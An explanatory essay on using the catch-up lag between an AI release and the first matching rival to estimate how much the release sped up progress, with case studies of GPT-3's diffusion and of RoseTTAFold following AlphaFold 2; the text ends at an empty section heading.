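# Competitor catch-up lags as evidence of how much an AI release sped up progress

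## What a catch-up lag measures and what it leaves out

A catch-up lag is the number of months between the first public appearance of an AI system and that of the first rival system to match it. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest ones, and several Chinese developers follow some months behind. When one company releases a system that no rival can match, others usually catch up before long, judging by benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

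A catch-up lag gives a rough idea of how far ahead the leader was. A one-year lag means that the leader gave the world the system a year early, as some people assume, only if rivals would also have needed that year without the leader's system to learn from. They may well have needed longer, because the leader's system let them see that the technology was possible, read about how it worked, and point to it when raising money.

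*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) traces how other developers came to build models like GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI made public in May 2020. It quotes the researcher Toby Shevlane on critics who thought the GPT-3 paper itself was dangerous. The GPT-3 paper showed many onlookers that sheer scale brings impressive abilities, and the critics believed this sped up the field and gave the world less time to prepare. Measuring how much less time requires comparing when developers made this progress with when they would have made it without the paper, and nobody can observe the second date.

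### Lag, pull-forward and spillover

Call the day on which the first system appears in public F, and the day on which the first matching rival appears R. The counterfactual date, C, is the day on which a matching system would have appeared if the first developer had not acted as it did. Anyone can look up F and R. C is always an estimate. Three differences between these dates matter:

- the catch-up lag, L = R − F
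- the pull-forward, A = C − F, which is the acceleration people want to know
- the spillover, S = C − R, which is the number of months by which the first release brought the rival's system forward

Going from F to C by way of R gives

A = C − F = (R − F) + (C − R) = L + S.

This is true by definition, so it settles nothing without an estimate of S. If rivals made independent progress and would have finished on the same day anyway, S is zero and the pull-forward equals the lag. If the release helped them, S is positive and the pull-forward is longer than the lag. If the release hindered them, S is negative and the pull-forward is shorter than the lag.

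A release can help rivals catch up in several ways. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power manage to stay close to them. They can invent better methods themselves, replicate the leaders' methods, or train on text that the leaders' models produce (loosely known as distillation). Developers may invent better methods without any help from the leader's release, but replication and distillation are imitation, and both make S positive. Epoch AI also describes a "four minute mile" effect, named after the running record. Once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and work hard on it, even if they know little about the method. Another form of help is induced investment, meaning the money, chips and staff that rivals commit because of the release.

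A release can also make rivals reach the same result later than they would have without it, though this effect gets less attention. A rival may cancel its project because the leader has already taken the credit or the customers, or redirect it towards something the leader has not done. The leader may also use its new fame to hire the rival's engineers.

Some invented numbers, in months, show how much depends on S:

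| What the release did to the rival | L | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the rival worked independently | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Saved it six months through imitation | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Set it back three months | 12 | −3 | 9 |
| Nothing: two developers ran a close race | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Let it copy fast, saving fourteen months | 4 | 14 | 18 |

A short lag is hard to interpret. A four-month lag fits a close race, in which the leader's release changed little because a rival was about to finish anyway. It fits equally well a release so easy to copy that a rival did in four months what would otherwise have taken it eighteen. In that second case, the release pulled progress forward by eighteen months, as much as if the rival had taken a year and imitation had saved it six months. So "they caught up in four months" is weak support for "it would have happened anyway", and lags that shrink over the years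 might mean that developers have drawn level or only that copying has become easier.

### The rival that would have been first

The discussion so far has assumed a single rival. If there are several, the counterfactual date is when the first of them would have finished in the leader's absence, and that rival may not be the one that caught up first.

Suppose company X copies the leader and matches it in month 4, but would have needed until month 18 on its own. Company Y ignores the release and finishes its own system in month 10. The catch-up lag is 4 months, set by X. Adding the 14 months X saved gives 18, which overstates the pull-forward, because Y would still have finished in month 10 without the leader. The pull-forward is 10 months, so the correct S in the formula is 6. In general, the pull-forward is the smallest sum of lag and spillover for any single rival. Using only the fastest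 copier's sum gives an upper bound on the pull-forward.

The catch-up lag is more misleading if Y gives up. Suppose Y was on course to finish in month 7 but dropped the project after seeing the leader's release. The pull-forward is then 7 months, but the only matching system on record is X's, and nobody outside Y knows the project existed. Rivals that the release discouraged are the most likely to have no recorded date.

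The number of candidates is usually small. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked respondents from about 130 American lines of business how many firms could duplicate a major innovation in their industry, and the typical answer was three to five. With so few firms, it is feasible to ask about each one's plans, but the counterfactual date can move by months if one firm changes its plans.

Even if a rival's release-day plans leak, they are an imperfect guide to what it would have done without the leader, because it made them knowing that the leader existed. Levin and colleagues point out that easy learning from competitors weakens the incentive to do research, though it can also make a firm's own research more productive. A company that expected to follow may have invested less than it would have with nobody to follow.

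### Three things the leader might have done instead

"If the first developer had not acted as it did" can describe at least three scenarios, and people who argue about a release often have different ones in mind. The developer might never have built the system, might have built and released it but kept the methods secret, or might have built it and not released it.

Take again a lag of 12 months and a rival that would have needed 18 alone. Suppose that of the six months saved, three came from learning that such a system was possible, one from the published methods, and two from training on the system's outputs. (Real savings overlap and do not add up so neatly.)

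If the leader had never built the system, all six months of help would have been lost and a matching system would have appeared in month 18. This is the simplest meaning of "pull-forward."

If the leader had released the system but kept the methods secret, the first system's date would have been the same, and the rival's system would have arrived a month later, in month 13. The only effect of publishing the methods was therefore to bring the second system forward by a month.

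If the leader had kept the system to itself and nothing had leaked, the public would have waited until month 18 for the rival's version. The leader would still have had the capability all along and could have used it to build the next one. Cottier reports that at least two people at leading laboratories agreed, in informal conversation, that word sometimes passes between laboratories before publication, and a 2020 magazine article seems to describe OpenAI's image generator DALL-E eleven months before OpenAI announced it. If the rival had heard a rumour that the system was possible, it would still have saved three of the six months and arrived in month 15.

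When a company defends a launch by saying that someone else would have built the system anyway, it is comparing the launch with a world in which it never built the system. Its critics may be asking why it published the recipe, which accounts for only one of the eighteen months in this example. In another case, the recipe could account for seventeen. The great surge of public attention to GPT-3 came some time after the paper, when people with access to the model showed on Twitter what they could make it do. Cottier thinks that GPT-3 sped up both Google and DeepMind, but could not tell whether the cause was inside knowledge, the paper or the later publicity.

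All three worlds remove one act and keep the leader's earlier history. If a rival built on papers the leader had published years before, the benefit from those papers is present on both sides of the comparison and adds nothing to S.

### Public dates and internal dates

Developers do not publish a system on the day they finish it. They test it, write it up, build a product around it, and sometimes hold it back on purpose. The lag between finishing dates is therefore

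internal lag = public lag + the leader's delay − the rival's delay.

If the leader finished its model seven months before releasing it and the rival finished its own one month before release, a public lag of 12 months corresponds to an internal lag of 12 + 7 − 1 = 18 months.

A seven-month gap between training a model and publishing it is realistic. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out", and that OpenAI had delayed the paper. Cottier's best guess is that training ended in October 2019, seven months before publication. Evaluation and writing would have taken about three of those months, leaving roughly four of deliberate delay. Epoch AI suspects a similar delay with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it hesitates to infer much from how quickly rivals followed.

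The correction can also go the other way. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, in November and December 2020 but published it only in December 2021. The gap between GPT-3 and Gopher is 19 months from publication to publication, 14 months from the end of one training run to the end of the other, and 7 months from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training. All three are sensible measures. The first is the gap between when outsiders learned of each model, the second is the gap between when each model existed, and the third is how long DeepMind had known about GPT-3 when it finished training Gopher. Comparing one of these figures with the lag for another pair of models is misleading if that lag is measured between different kinds of dates.

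The formula works with either public or internal dates, so long as F, R and C are all of the same kind. The choice does matter for judging imitation, because a rival can learn only from what it has seen. Suppose the leader finishes a system and releases it seven months later. The rival finishes a matching system one month before that release and publishes it two months after the release. The rival was six months behind and, unless there were leaks, had nothing to copy, but the public lag of two months looks like quick copying. The release may still have hurried the rival into publishing, in which case S is positive on public dates and zero on internal ones.

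### Evidence for each explanation

We cannot tell from the lag alone whether the rival was already close behind or copied the release quickly. Telling these apart requires evidence from inside the rival developer: when its project began, what method it used, what its staff say, and when it ordered its chips.

If a rival's project began before the release, that points to independent progress. Without documents showing when the project began, the length of the lag gives a rough check, because copying takes time too. Cottier estimates that Meta's OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to reproduce GPT-3, took 78 days from the start of the project to the trained model, including 33 days for the training run. The paper came out four months later. Cottier thinks a developer that already has models of the previous size could go from a new idea to a published GPT-3-scale model in about four months. Epoch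 AI allows three months for a new training run alone. So a rival that matches a very large model within two or three months had probably started before the release. This check is less reliable for methods that build on an existing model, which can be much quicker because they don't require training from scratch.

An early start does not make S zero either. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, months before GPT-3 became public. But he said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". By his account, the project began independently and still had a positive spillover, but its start date does not show how large that spillover was.

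A rival's method is informative mainly when it differs from the leader's. A rival that reached the same ability by a visibly different method did not copy the leader's, though it may still have benefited from knowing that the ability was achievable. Similar methods are harder to interpret, because both developers read the same papers. Rivals can also get help from a third party. OPT-175B and several other models similar to GPT-3 used parts of Megatron-LM, training software from the chipmaker Nvidia. But Nvidia's engineers had to work out for themselves what OpenAI had left out of the GPT-3 paper, and GPT-3 may be part of the reason they did so, which means that even third-party help can trace back to the first release.

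Distillation might leave traces in a model's writing. Some analysts count the words and phrases that each model overuses and compare models to build something like a family tree. One could conclude from this evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI mentions this but is unsure how much weight to give it, having also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models contain data from DeepSeek.

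Staff are often the only people who know whether a release changed their employer's plans, but they are not neutral. Researchers like to think they had the idea themselves, and a company accused of copying has legal reasons to deny it. Staff answers can also be vague. Irving, for example, did not specify whether "GPT-3" meant inside knowledge of the model, the paper or the publicity, and each implies a different counterfactual. Testimony against interest, such as an engineer's admission that the team dropped its own design after reading the leader's paper, deserves more weight than a claim of independence. It is also the best hope of finding a negative spillover, because the only record of a cancelled project may be its staff's memories.

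Chip orders are harder to embellish. A developer that had ordered enough chips before the release would have had the computing power anyway, so the release could have saved it research time but not the wait for hardware. A jump in orders just after the release suggests that the release prompted the investment. Hardware matters here because access to computing power was the largest obstacle for developers who wanted a model like GPT-3, ahead of expertise, according to Cottier. The main drawback of this evidence is that a large company orders chips for its whole business, so an order does not show which model the buyer had in mind, and the buyer may not have decided.

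One can also estimate C directly, without using rivals, by extending the trend from before the release. Cottier did this for GPT-3 and concluded that it came about 11 months earlier than people would have expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The 11 months is a weighted average of three estimates. Two of them, 25 months and 2 months, come from trends in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and the third, 12 months, comes from a researcher's offhand remark. Because the result can range from two months to about two years depending on how the trend is read, this method is not much firmer than an informed guess about S.

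### Imitation time in other industries

Economists measured how quickly competitors copy new products long before anyone measured catch-up lags between AI models. "Imitation Costs and Patents", published in 1981 by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, was the first empirical study of the subject. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they picked major firms in the north-eastern United States more or less at random from four industries (chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery) and gathered data on 48 new products. Competitors had already imitated 34 of these. For the other 14, the innovating firms supplied estimates, which the economists judged reliable.

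Across the products studied, imitation took on average about 70% of the innovator's time and about 65% of its cost. The times varied widely. For about half the products, imitation took either less than 40% or more than 100% of the innovator's time. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that no patent disclosed. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

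The 70% describes imitation time, not a catch-up lag, so it can't be applied directly to AI. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, defines imitation time as the time from the beginning of the imitator's applied research to the day its product goes on sale. That research may begin before or after the innovator's launch, which is when a catch-up lag begins. Suppose an innovator needed 30 months and an imitator needs 21, a ratio of 0.70. The catch-up lag is 21 months if the imitator begins on the day of the launch, 9 months if it began a year earlier, and 27 months if it waits half a year.

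The ratio doesn't give S either. It compares the imitator's time with the innovator's, while spillover is how much sooner the imitator finishes than it would have without the innovation. A firm with weaker engineers might take 35 months to copy what the innovator did in 30, but would have needed 60 with nothing to copy. Its ratio is above 1.00, yet its spillover is 25 months if it would have started on the same day in both cases.

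Levin and colleagues came closer to the catch-up lag by asking managers how long it takes to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. In the typical industry, managers answered one to three years for major innovations. For ordinary innovations without a patent, the most common answer was six to twelve months. These are managers' impressions, but they roughly agree with Mansfield's work, including a later survey in which he found that rivals usually needed six to twelve months just to learn what a new product was and how it worked. By contrast, an AI developer's rivals can often query a new model on the day of its release.

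The same managers rated seven ways of learning about a competitor's technology on a scale from 1 to 7. For new products, independent research and development scored highest, at 5.00, followed by reverse engineering at 4.83 and licensing at 4.62. Reading patents, hiring the competitor's staff and going to technical meetings all scored lower. A firm counts in the survey as doing independent research even if it learned from a competitor's product that something could be done and then worked out how to do it in its own laboratory. If the firm would otherwise have started two years later, the competitor's product still had a positive spillover, so the high score for independent research is not quite evidence of independent progress.

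## GPT-3: seven months to a better model, two years to an open copy

GPT-3 is one of the best-documented cases of rivals catching up. In 2022, Cottier spent about 500 hours finding out who had built similar models, when, and with what help. He consulted about 30 people, more than half of whom had worked on large language models. Rethink Priorities published the results as *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which includes case studies of nine models, GPT-3 among them. Much of the data is rough, and his upper estimates are often ten times his lower ones. Cottier also warns that his database is incomplete and doesn't always draw on the most reliable source.

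### Which models count

Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it learned by predicting text, uses its whole network for every word (a "dense" model), and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. GPT-3 took about three times that many. Seven of the nine models in the case studies qualify, and a wider survey up to September 2022 found 13.

This definition is mostly about how a developer made a model, not how good the model is. LaMDA-PT, a Google model from 2021, qualifies but was probably worse than GPT-3. PanGu-alpha, from Huawei and several Chinese partners, had more parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) than GPT-3, but its developers used about a sixth as much training compute as GPT-3's, and it was clearly weaker. So the time until the first "GPT-3-like" model may differ from the time a rival took to catch up.

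Cottier distinguishes four routes by which such a model can spread:

- open publication: the developer makes the model itself available
- replication: a rival trains a model of identical design from scratch and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks
- incremental research: a rival changes the method a little and gets something comparable or better
- multiple discovery: two developers reach the same result independently

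Multiple discovery is independent progress and replication is imitation, but incremental research is harder to classify as either. Cottier classes all nine rival models that met his definition before May 2022 as incremental research. He thinks their developers could probably have replicated GPT-3 but had more to gain from beating it or from building something different, such as a model for Chinese. But a company that had never considered a large model before GPT-3 and a company already halfway to building one would both have produced something a little different and perhaps a little larger. Both would count as incremental research, although GPT-3 might have saved the first company years and the second a few weeks.

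### Which dates count

DeepMind's Gopher caught up with GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compared Gopher with the best published language-model results on 124 tasks, and Gopher did better on 100. Cottier is 90% confident that it was the first model to outperform GPT-3. The length of DeepMind's lag is less clear, because any of the dates below could mark its end.

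| Event | Date | Months after the GPT-3 paper (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes training Gopher | December 2020 | 7 |
| Naver announces HyperClova | May 2021 | 12 |
| AI21 Labs announces Jurassic-1-Jumbo | August 2021 | 14 |
| DeepMind publishes Gopher | December 2021 | 18 |
| Meta publishes OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 |

(The GPT-3 paper came out on 28 May 2020, so counting by calendar month gives 19 months for Gopher's publication, not 18.)

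Cottier's figure of seven months is a reasonable measure of how fast DeepMind reacted to GPT-3, if it was reacting, but it understates OpenAI's lead. GPT-3 finished training 14 months before Gopher did. The gap would also have been 14 months if both companies had published as soon as they could, which Cottier estimates was January 2020 for GPT-3 and March 2021 for Gopher.

Two possible rivals to GPT-3 became public before DeepMind's Gopher. The South Korean internet company Naver announced HyperClova, a Korean-language model, a year after GPT-3. Cottier gives only a 50% chance that it was at least as powerful as GPT-3, partly because estimates of its training compute differ by a factor of ten. If HyperClova doesn't count, the next candidate is Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs. Measured between public appearances, the catch-up lag is 12 months with HyperClova or 14 with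 Jurassic-1-Jumbo. In the summer of 2021, anyone relying on announcements would not have known that DeepMind had overtaken GPT-3 the previous winter.

Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt explicitly aimed at copying GPT-3, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Judging by how quickly it trained and published the model, Meta seems to have begun only about 16 months after the paper. Most of the lag passed before Meta started, so it is better evidence of when Meta wanted such a model than of how hard GPT-3 was to copy.

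It is also doubtful that OPT-175B matched GPT-3. On the 14 benchmarks that both developers reported, it scored about 2% worse on average, just inside Cottier's threshold. In January 2023 he added a note that it was very likely significantly worse overall. It was not fully open either, since researchers had to apply for the trained parameters. Cottier was 90% confident that, as of mid-November 2022, no model that anyone could download was clearly better than GPT-3. By that stricter standard, an open equivalent took more than 29 months.

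### What held rivals back and what helped them

Rethink Priorities gives these estimates of what the original and the copy cost, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

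Better chips explain most of the difference. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, and Meta used its successor, the A100, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work. Meta also seems to have kept its chips busier. Little of this saving is spillover from GPT-3, because Nvidia would presumably have sold better chips by 2022 anyway.

Computing was the main obstacle for most developers. On average, a project to build a GPT-3-like model spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries (90% interval 3 to 81). EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, tried to replicate GPT-3 but built a much smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B, because it could not get enough chips. Sid Black, the model's main contributor, put the chance that the group had the skills to replicate GPT-3 at 40–50%. Cottier suspects this is too high, because the group never got far enough to face the problems of training at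 full scale.

Expertise was the next obstacle, but money could partly make up for a lack of it. Cottier estimates that four people with two years' combined experience could have replicated GPT-3 with about $10 million for computing, because they could afford wasted runs, but that only the best three to seven laboratories could have done it with $2 million.

Cottier ranks publicity first among the things that sped rivals up. OpenAI had tried to avoid it by writing a deliberately dull paper and skipping its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July 2020, then reached the peak in the week of 19 July, when the Twitter demonstrations took off. GPT-3's share of all searches was highest in China, followed by South Korea, and several of the models that followed came from those two countries. That fits the idea that publicity drew in rivals, but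 few people in China use Google, so the Chinese figure may not mean much. Naver brought in new supercomputers in October 2020. GPT-3 may have prompted the purchase, or Naver may have ordered them before GPT-3 appeared.

Sponsored computing came next. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free use of its chips, and French research agencies contributed about €3 million of computing to BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size. Open-source training software such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM also helped. Cottier estimates that EleutherAI saved about a month by copying the training settings in the GPT-3 paper, and that the lack of good public code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks.

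These factors explain why so many developers followed OpenAI, but they explain less about how much GPT-3 sped up progress, because a group like EleutherAI was unlikely to have built the first such model if GPT-3 hadn't existed. Google and DeepMind were the most likely to have done so, and they needed neither free chips nor anyone else's software.

### Google and DeepMind had the means

By Cottier's account, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3, but hadn't realized how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models would improve with size. OpenAI had published evidence of this predictable improvement in January 2020, in a paper on "scaling laws", which are formulas for how a model's prediction errors shrink as its size, data and training compute grow. GPT-3 then confirmed that larger models brought real gains.

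Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but she couldn't say whether building such a model would have been a priority. The later releases fit her account. DeepMind, which was already scaling up its models, surpassed GPT-3 in seven months. Google had been paying less attention and took about 18 months to produce PaLM, which was far better.

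Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who was working at Tesla when the GPT-3 paper appeared, also says it changed his mind (quoted in Willison 2024). Around 2011, he recalls, he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as large, because the field was short of ideas. The paper convinced him that simply training a larger model would bring improvements on many practical tasks.

"Insight" may not be quite the right word, because the idea was already available. Rae and colleagues note that another team had independently found a similar scaling law for an older type of language model. Turc found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but did not think it had surprised researchers at the cutting edge. Google and DeepMind perhaps lacked enough conviction to spend tens of millions of dollars on the idea, and OpenAI's bet removed much of that risk for everyone else.

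Google and DeepMind benefited from GPT-3 mainly by seeing that it worked. Cottier doubts that anything else OpenAI published about the model made much difference to them. If he is right, OpenAI could have kept its training details secret and still sped up its strongest rivals almost as much.

### The six-month estimate

Cottier's best guess is that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, another developer would have built a model with GPT-3's abilities or discovered the scaling laws within six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

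He started from his trend-based estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months early. He then used his judgement to lower this to six months, because Turc had not found GPT-3 very surprising and because leading developers had been taking more interest in this kind of model since about 2018. He also widened the interval, because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning.

Cottier does not think multiple discovery played a significant part. One of his reasons is that no rival announced a GPT-3-like model for a year. He thinks a year is more than enough time to build one, so the rivals probably started after GPT-3 came out. Gopher complicates this argument because DeepMind had begun work on it earlier and did not announce the finished model for a year.

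The same problem affects Cottier's treatment of hidden rivals. A developer might have been about to publish a similar model in the spring of 2020 and held it back to avoid looking second. Cottier considers this less than 50% likely, partly because such a developer would probably have published an improved version within six months, and nobody did. But DeepMind waited twice that long to publish Gopher. A senior member of OpenAI's staff recalled the fear that a competitor would publish first while they delayed the GPT-3 paper, but nobody has shown that a competitor was close.

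Another problem is that Cottier uses the same six months for two quantities. One is the time GPT-3 saved Google and DeepMind, which is a spillover. The other is the wait until another developer would have made the discovery, which sounds like a pull-forward. If the wait runs from the GPT-3 paper to a finished model, it ends in November 2020. That can't be right, because DeepMind did not finish Gopher until December, even with GPT-3 to motivate it. The estimate makes more sense if the other developer finds only the scaling laws in those six months and must build the model afterward.

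If the six months are spillover, DeepMind would have finished Gopher around June 2021 without GPT-3. GPT-3 therefore brought large language models forward by about 13 months, counting from the GPT-3 paper, or by 8 to 25 months using Cottier's interval for the spillover. Counting from the end of GPT-3's training, probably in October 2019, the figure is about 20 months. These estimates assume that no other developer would have beaten DeepMind, but six months is probably less than half of the true figure.

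### Three to seven years without OpenAI's bets

Some people think OpenAI's effect was far larger. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (Critch, 2023) called for less vilification of OpenAI. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, replied that OpenAI had mostly done harm by using up three to seven years in which people could have prepared for advanced AI. In the commenter's view, somebody would have developed abilities like those of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022, that much later if OpenAI had not bet on scaling up GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and on training models with human feedback. In this kind of training, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained further to give answers they prefer. The commenter described the number as "just my eyeballing" and asked for better ones.

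Cottier and the commenter consider different counterfactuals, so the large gap between their estimates is not a direct disagreement. Cottier's six months assumes that two papers were not published but that OpenAI still has GPT-3. The commenter assumes that the decision to build GPT-3 was never made and that the work on human feedback was never done. The estimates also have different endpoints, because GPT-3 in 2020 could continue a piece of text but was not yet a chatbot that millions of people would want to use.

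Part of the gap between the estimates exists because they cover different developments. If GPT-3 was about 13 months ahead of its time, and if delays at each step simply add up, then human feedback and the making of a chatbot must account for another two to six years of the commenter's estimate, which seems like a lot. DeepMind had its own reasons to want a model that could converse. By Irving's account, his colleagues there began scaling up language models partly to use them for communication, and Rae and colleagues describe both prompting and further training to make Gopher hold a dialogue. Irving had come from OpenAI, so this work was not wholly independent of it. Human feedback may not have been essential either. If training on well-written sample conversations would have produced a similar chatbot, then the absence of OpenAI's work on feedback would have caused a shorter delay.

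Alternatively, the commenter could say that GPT-3 itself was years early. Cottier fitted five trend lines to the training compute of earlier models, and they reach GPT-3's level 9, 17, 22, 33 and 75 months after the real date. Only the 75-month estimate falls within three to seven years, and Cottier gave it a tenth of the weight because it rests on noisy data from a short period.

The two disagree most about how long Google and DeepMind would have gone without trying. The commenter believes that few organisations could have made OpenAI's bets and even fewer would have, and that progress depends more on new insights and on trying expensive ideas than on the price of computing. Turc's doubt about Google's priorities lends this some support. But the bet was getting cheaper every year. By 2022 the final training run for a model of GPT-3's size cost less than $2 million, which companies with far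 less money than Google could afford. A three-year delay is possible if everyone stayed sceptical. A seven-year delay is hard to believe, because every well-funded laboratory would have had to pass up an increasingly cheap experiment until late 2029.

Another commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* thought Google and others were probably only about six months from releasing chatbots. This estimate is consistent with the figure of three to seven years, because it excludes only the effect of OpenAI's releases and still includes the effect of its earlier work. By late 2022 Google had known about GPT-3 for two and a half years, and it might not have been six months from a release if OpenAI had never built GPT-3.

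## AlphaFold 2: an academic copy built from a conference talk

Cottier had to guess what GPT-3's rivals were planning and how fast they would have moved without GPT-3. The evidence on both points is better for AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first laboratory to come close to matching it has said where it got its ideas, and a contest had been tracking the field since 1994.

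A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take years, so biologists have long tried to compute it from the amino acid sequence. Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests how well they can predict shapes this way. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not published, or are about to work out. Competitors typically have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental results.

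The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had competed in the previous CASP round, writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that, as a rule of thumb, random predictions score about 20, predictions with roughly the right overall shape score about 50, and only predictions with the small details right score above 90. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview of the round by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), reports that another group beat it on only four targets.

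### What the talk gave away

The results came out on 30 November 2020, the first day of the CASP14 conference, as Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* reported. DeepMind also gave a short talk there about its method. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, list five design ideas that the talk revealed:

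- The network read the raw sequences of related proteins, lined up side by side. Earlier programs had worked from summary statistics of which positions tend to mutate together, a sign that they touch in the folded protein.
- It used attention, a mechanism that lets a network connect distant parts of the chain, in place of convolution, which works mainly on neighbouring points.
- It had one track for the sequences and another for a map of distances within the protein, and passed information back and forth between them.
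- It adjusted the positions of atoms in space directly, using a type of network that handles a molecule in the same way however it is turned.
- DeepMind trained all the parts together, judging them by the final three-dimensional shape.

The talk left out the exact architecture, the loss functions (the formulas that score a network's errors during training) and the details of training. AlQuraishi called it "almost entirely devoid of detail". He could not tell, for example, how the program got from a map of distances to positions in space. He recalled that two years earlier DeepMind had explained the first AlphaFold well enough for many groups to reproduce its results right away.

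David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had come second at CASP14. A team there, led by the postdoctoral researcher Minkyung Baek, tried different combinations of the five ideas. A two-track network did considerably better than the laboratory's contest entry. The team then added a third track, for positions in space, which exchanges information with the other two throughout. The team described the resulting network, RoseTTAFold, in a preprint in June 2021. *Science* published the paper on 15 July, the same day *Nature* published DeepMind's.

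"Our work is really based on their advances," Baker told *Science*, in a remark GeekWire quoted. In the paper, the team wrote that it had explored designs "incorporating related ideas". Without these statements, an outsider might have taken the third track, a real departure from AlphaFold 2, as a sign of independent progress.

None of the five ideas was entirely new. *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (Elofsson, 2022) traces the use of raw sequences to an earlier program. AlQuraishi had built one of the first programs trained end to end, and his group had spent two years on a method similar to DeepMind's for adjusting atoms in space. At about the same time as DeepMind, a team at Facebook developed a network that applies attention to related sequences. But nobody outside DeepMind knew that combining these ideas could produce nearly experimental accuracy. After the talk, the Baker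 laboratory could work on this combination with much less fear of wasting its time.

### How close the copy came

UW Medicine's press release, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, says that the Baker laboratory had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. According to the scientific paper, however, RoseTTAFold was still not as good as AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI's reading of the paper's graph puts RoseTTAFold's average TM-score, another measure of how well two shapes agree, at 80.3% on the CASP14 proteins, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold therefore fell about twice as far short of a perfect score. AlphaFold 2 was also tested blind, whereas the Baker laboratory ran RoseTTAFold on these proteins after the contest.

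RoseTTAFold used less computing power than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹, although this assumes a figure for how heavily the laboratory used its chips. The difference was larger for predictions. RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one gaming graphics card for a moderate-sized protein, not counting the search for related sequences, while DeepMind reported using several chips for days on individual predictions. Baek and colleagues suggest that some of the gap in accuracy may come from this difference in prediction, or from the memory limits that kept their network small. If so, the gap in scores exaggerates how much of DeepMind's method Baek's team had failed to work out.

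Whether RoseTTAFold matched AlphaFold 2 depends on the use. Baek and colleagues used it to interpret four sets of X-ray data that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and for which the laboratory's previous program was not accurate enough. Someone with a similar problem had most of what AlphaFold 2 could offer. But DeepMind's CASP14 predictions were remarkable because they got the details right, and RoseTTAFold fell just short of that standard. Elofsson also found the first version of RoseTTAFold much less useful than AlphaFold 2 for predicting how proteins bind to each other, although its developers had presented this as one of its strengths.

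Full copies of AlphaFold 2 took longer. Elofsson dates the clones OpenFold and Uni-Fold to roughly a year after DeepMind released its code, or about 20 months after CASP14. Their developers could work from the published method and code, but DeepMind had withheld the training code and some of the training data, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, and OpenFold's founders set out to fill that gap.

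RoseTTAFold's lag is about 7.5 months, measured from DeepMind's announcement to the two papers. Like the lags for GPT-3, it depends on the dates chosen. RoseTTAFold was already making predictions in a continuous blind test by 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the talk. AlphaFold 2 had existed since at least the summer of 2020, when DeepMind entered it in the contest, so the systems themselves were about ten to twelve months apart. Biologists were able to use RoseTTAFold first, and submitted more than 4,500 proteins to its server in about a month, before DeepMind had released anything they could run themselves.

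AlQuraishi (2021) says in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that DeepMind already planned to publish its code long before the RoseTTAFold preprint appeared. He reviewed DeepMind's papers, so he was in a position to know. His account contradicts the conclusion some people drew, that RoseTTAFold had forced DeepMind to publish the code.

### How early AlphaFold 2 was

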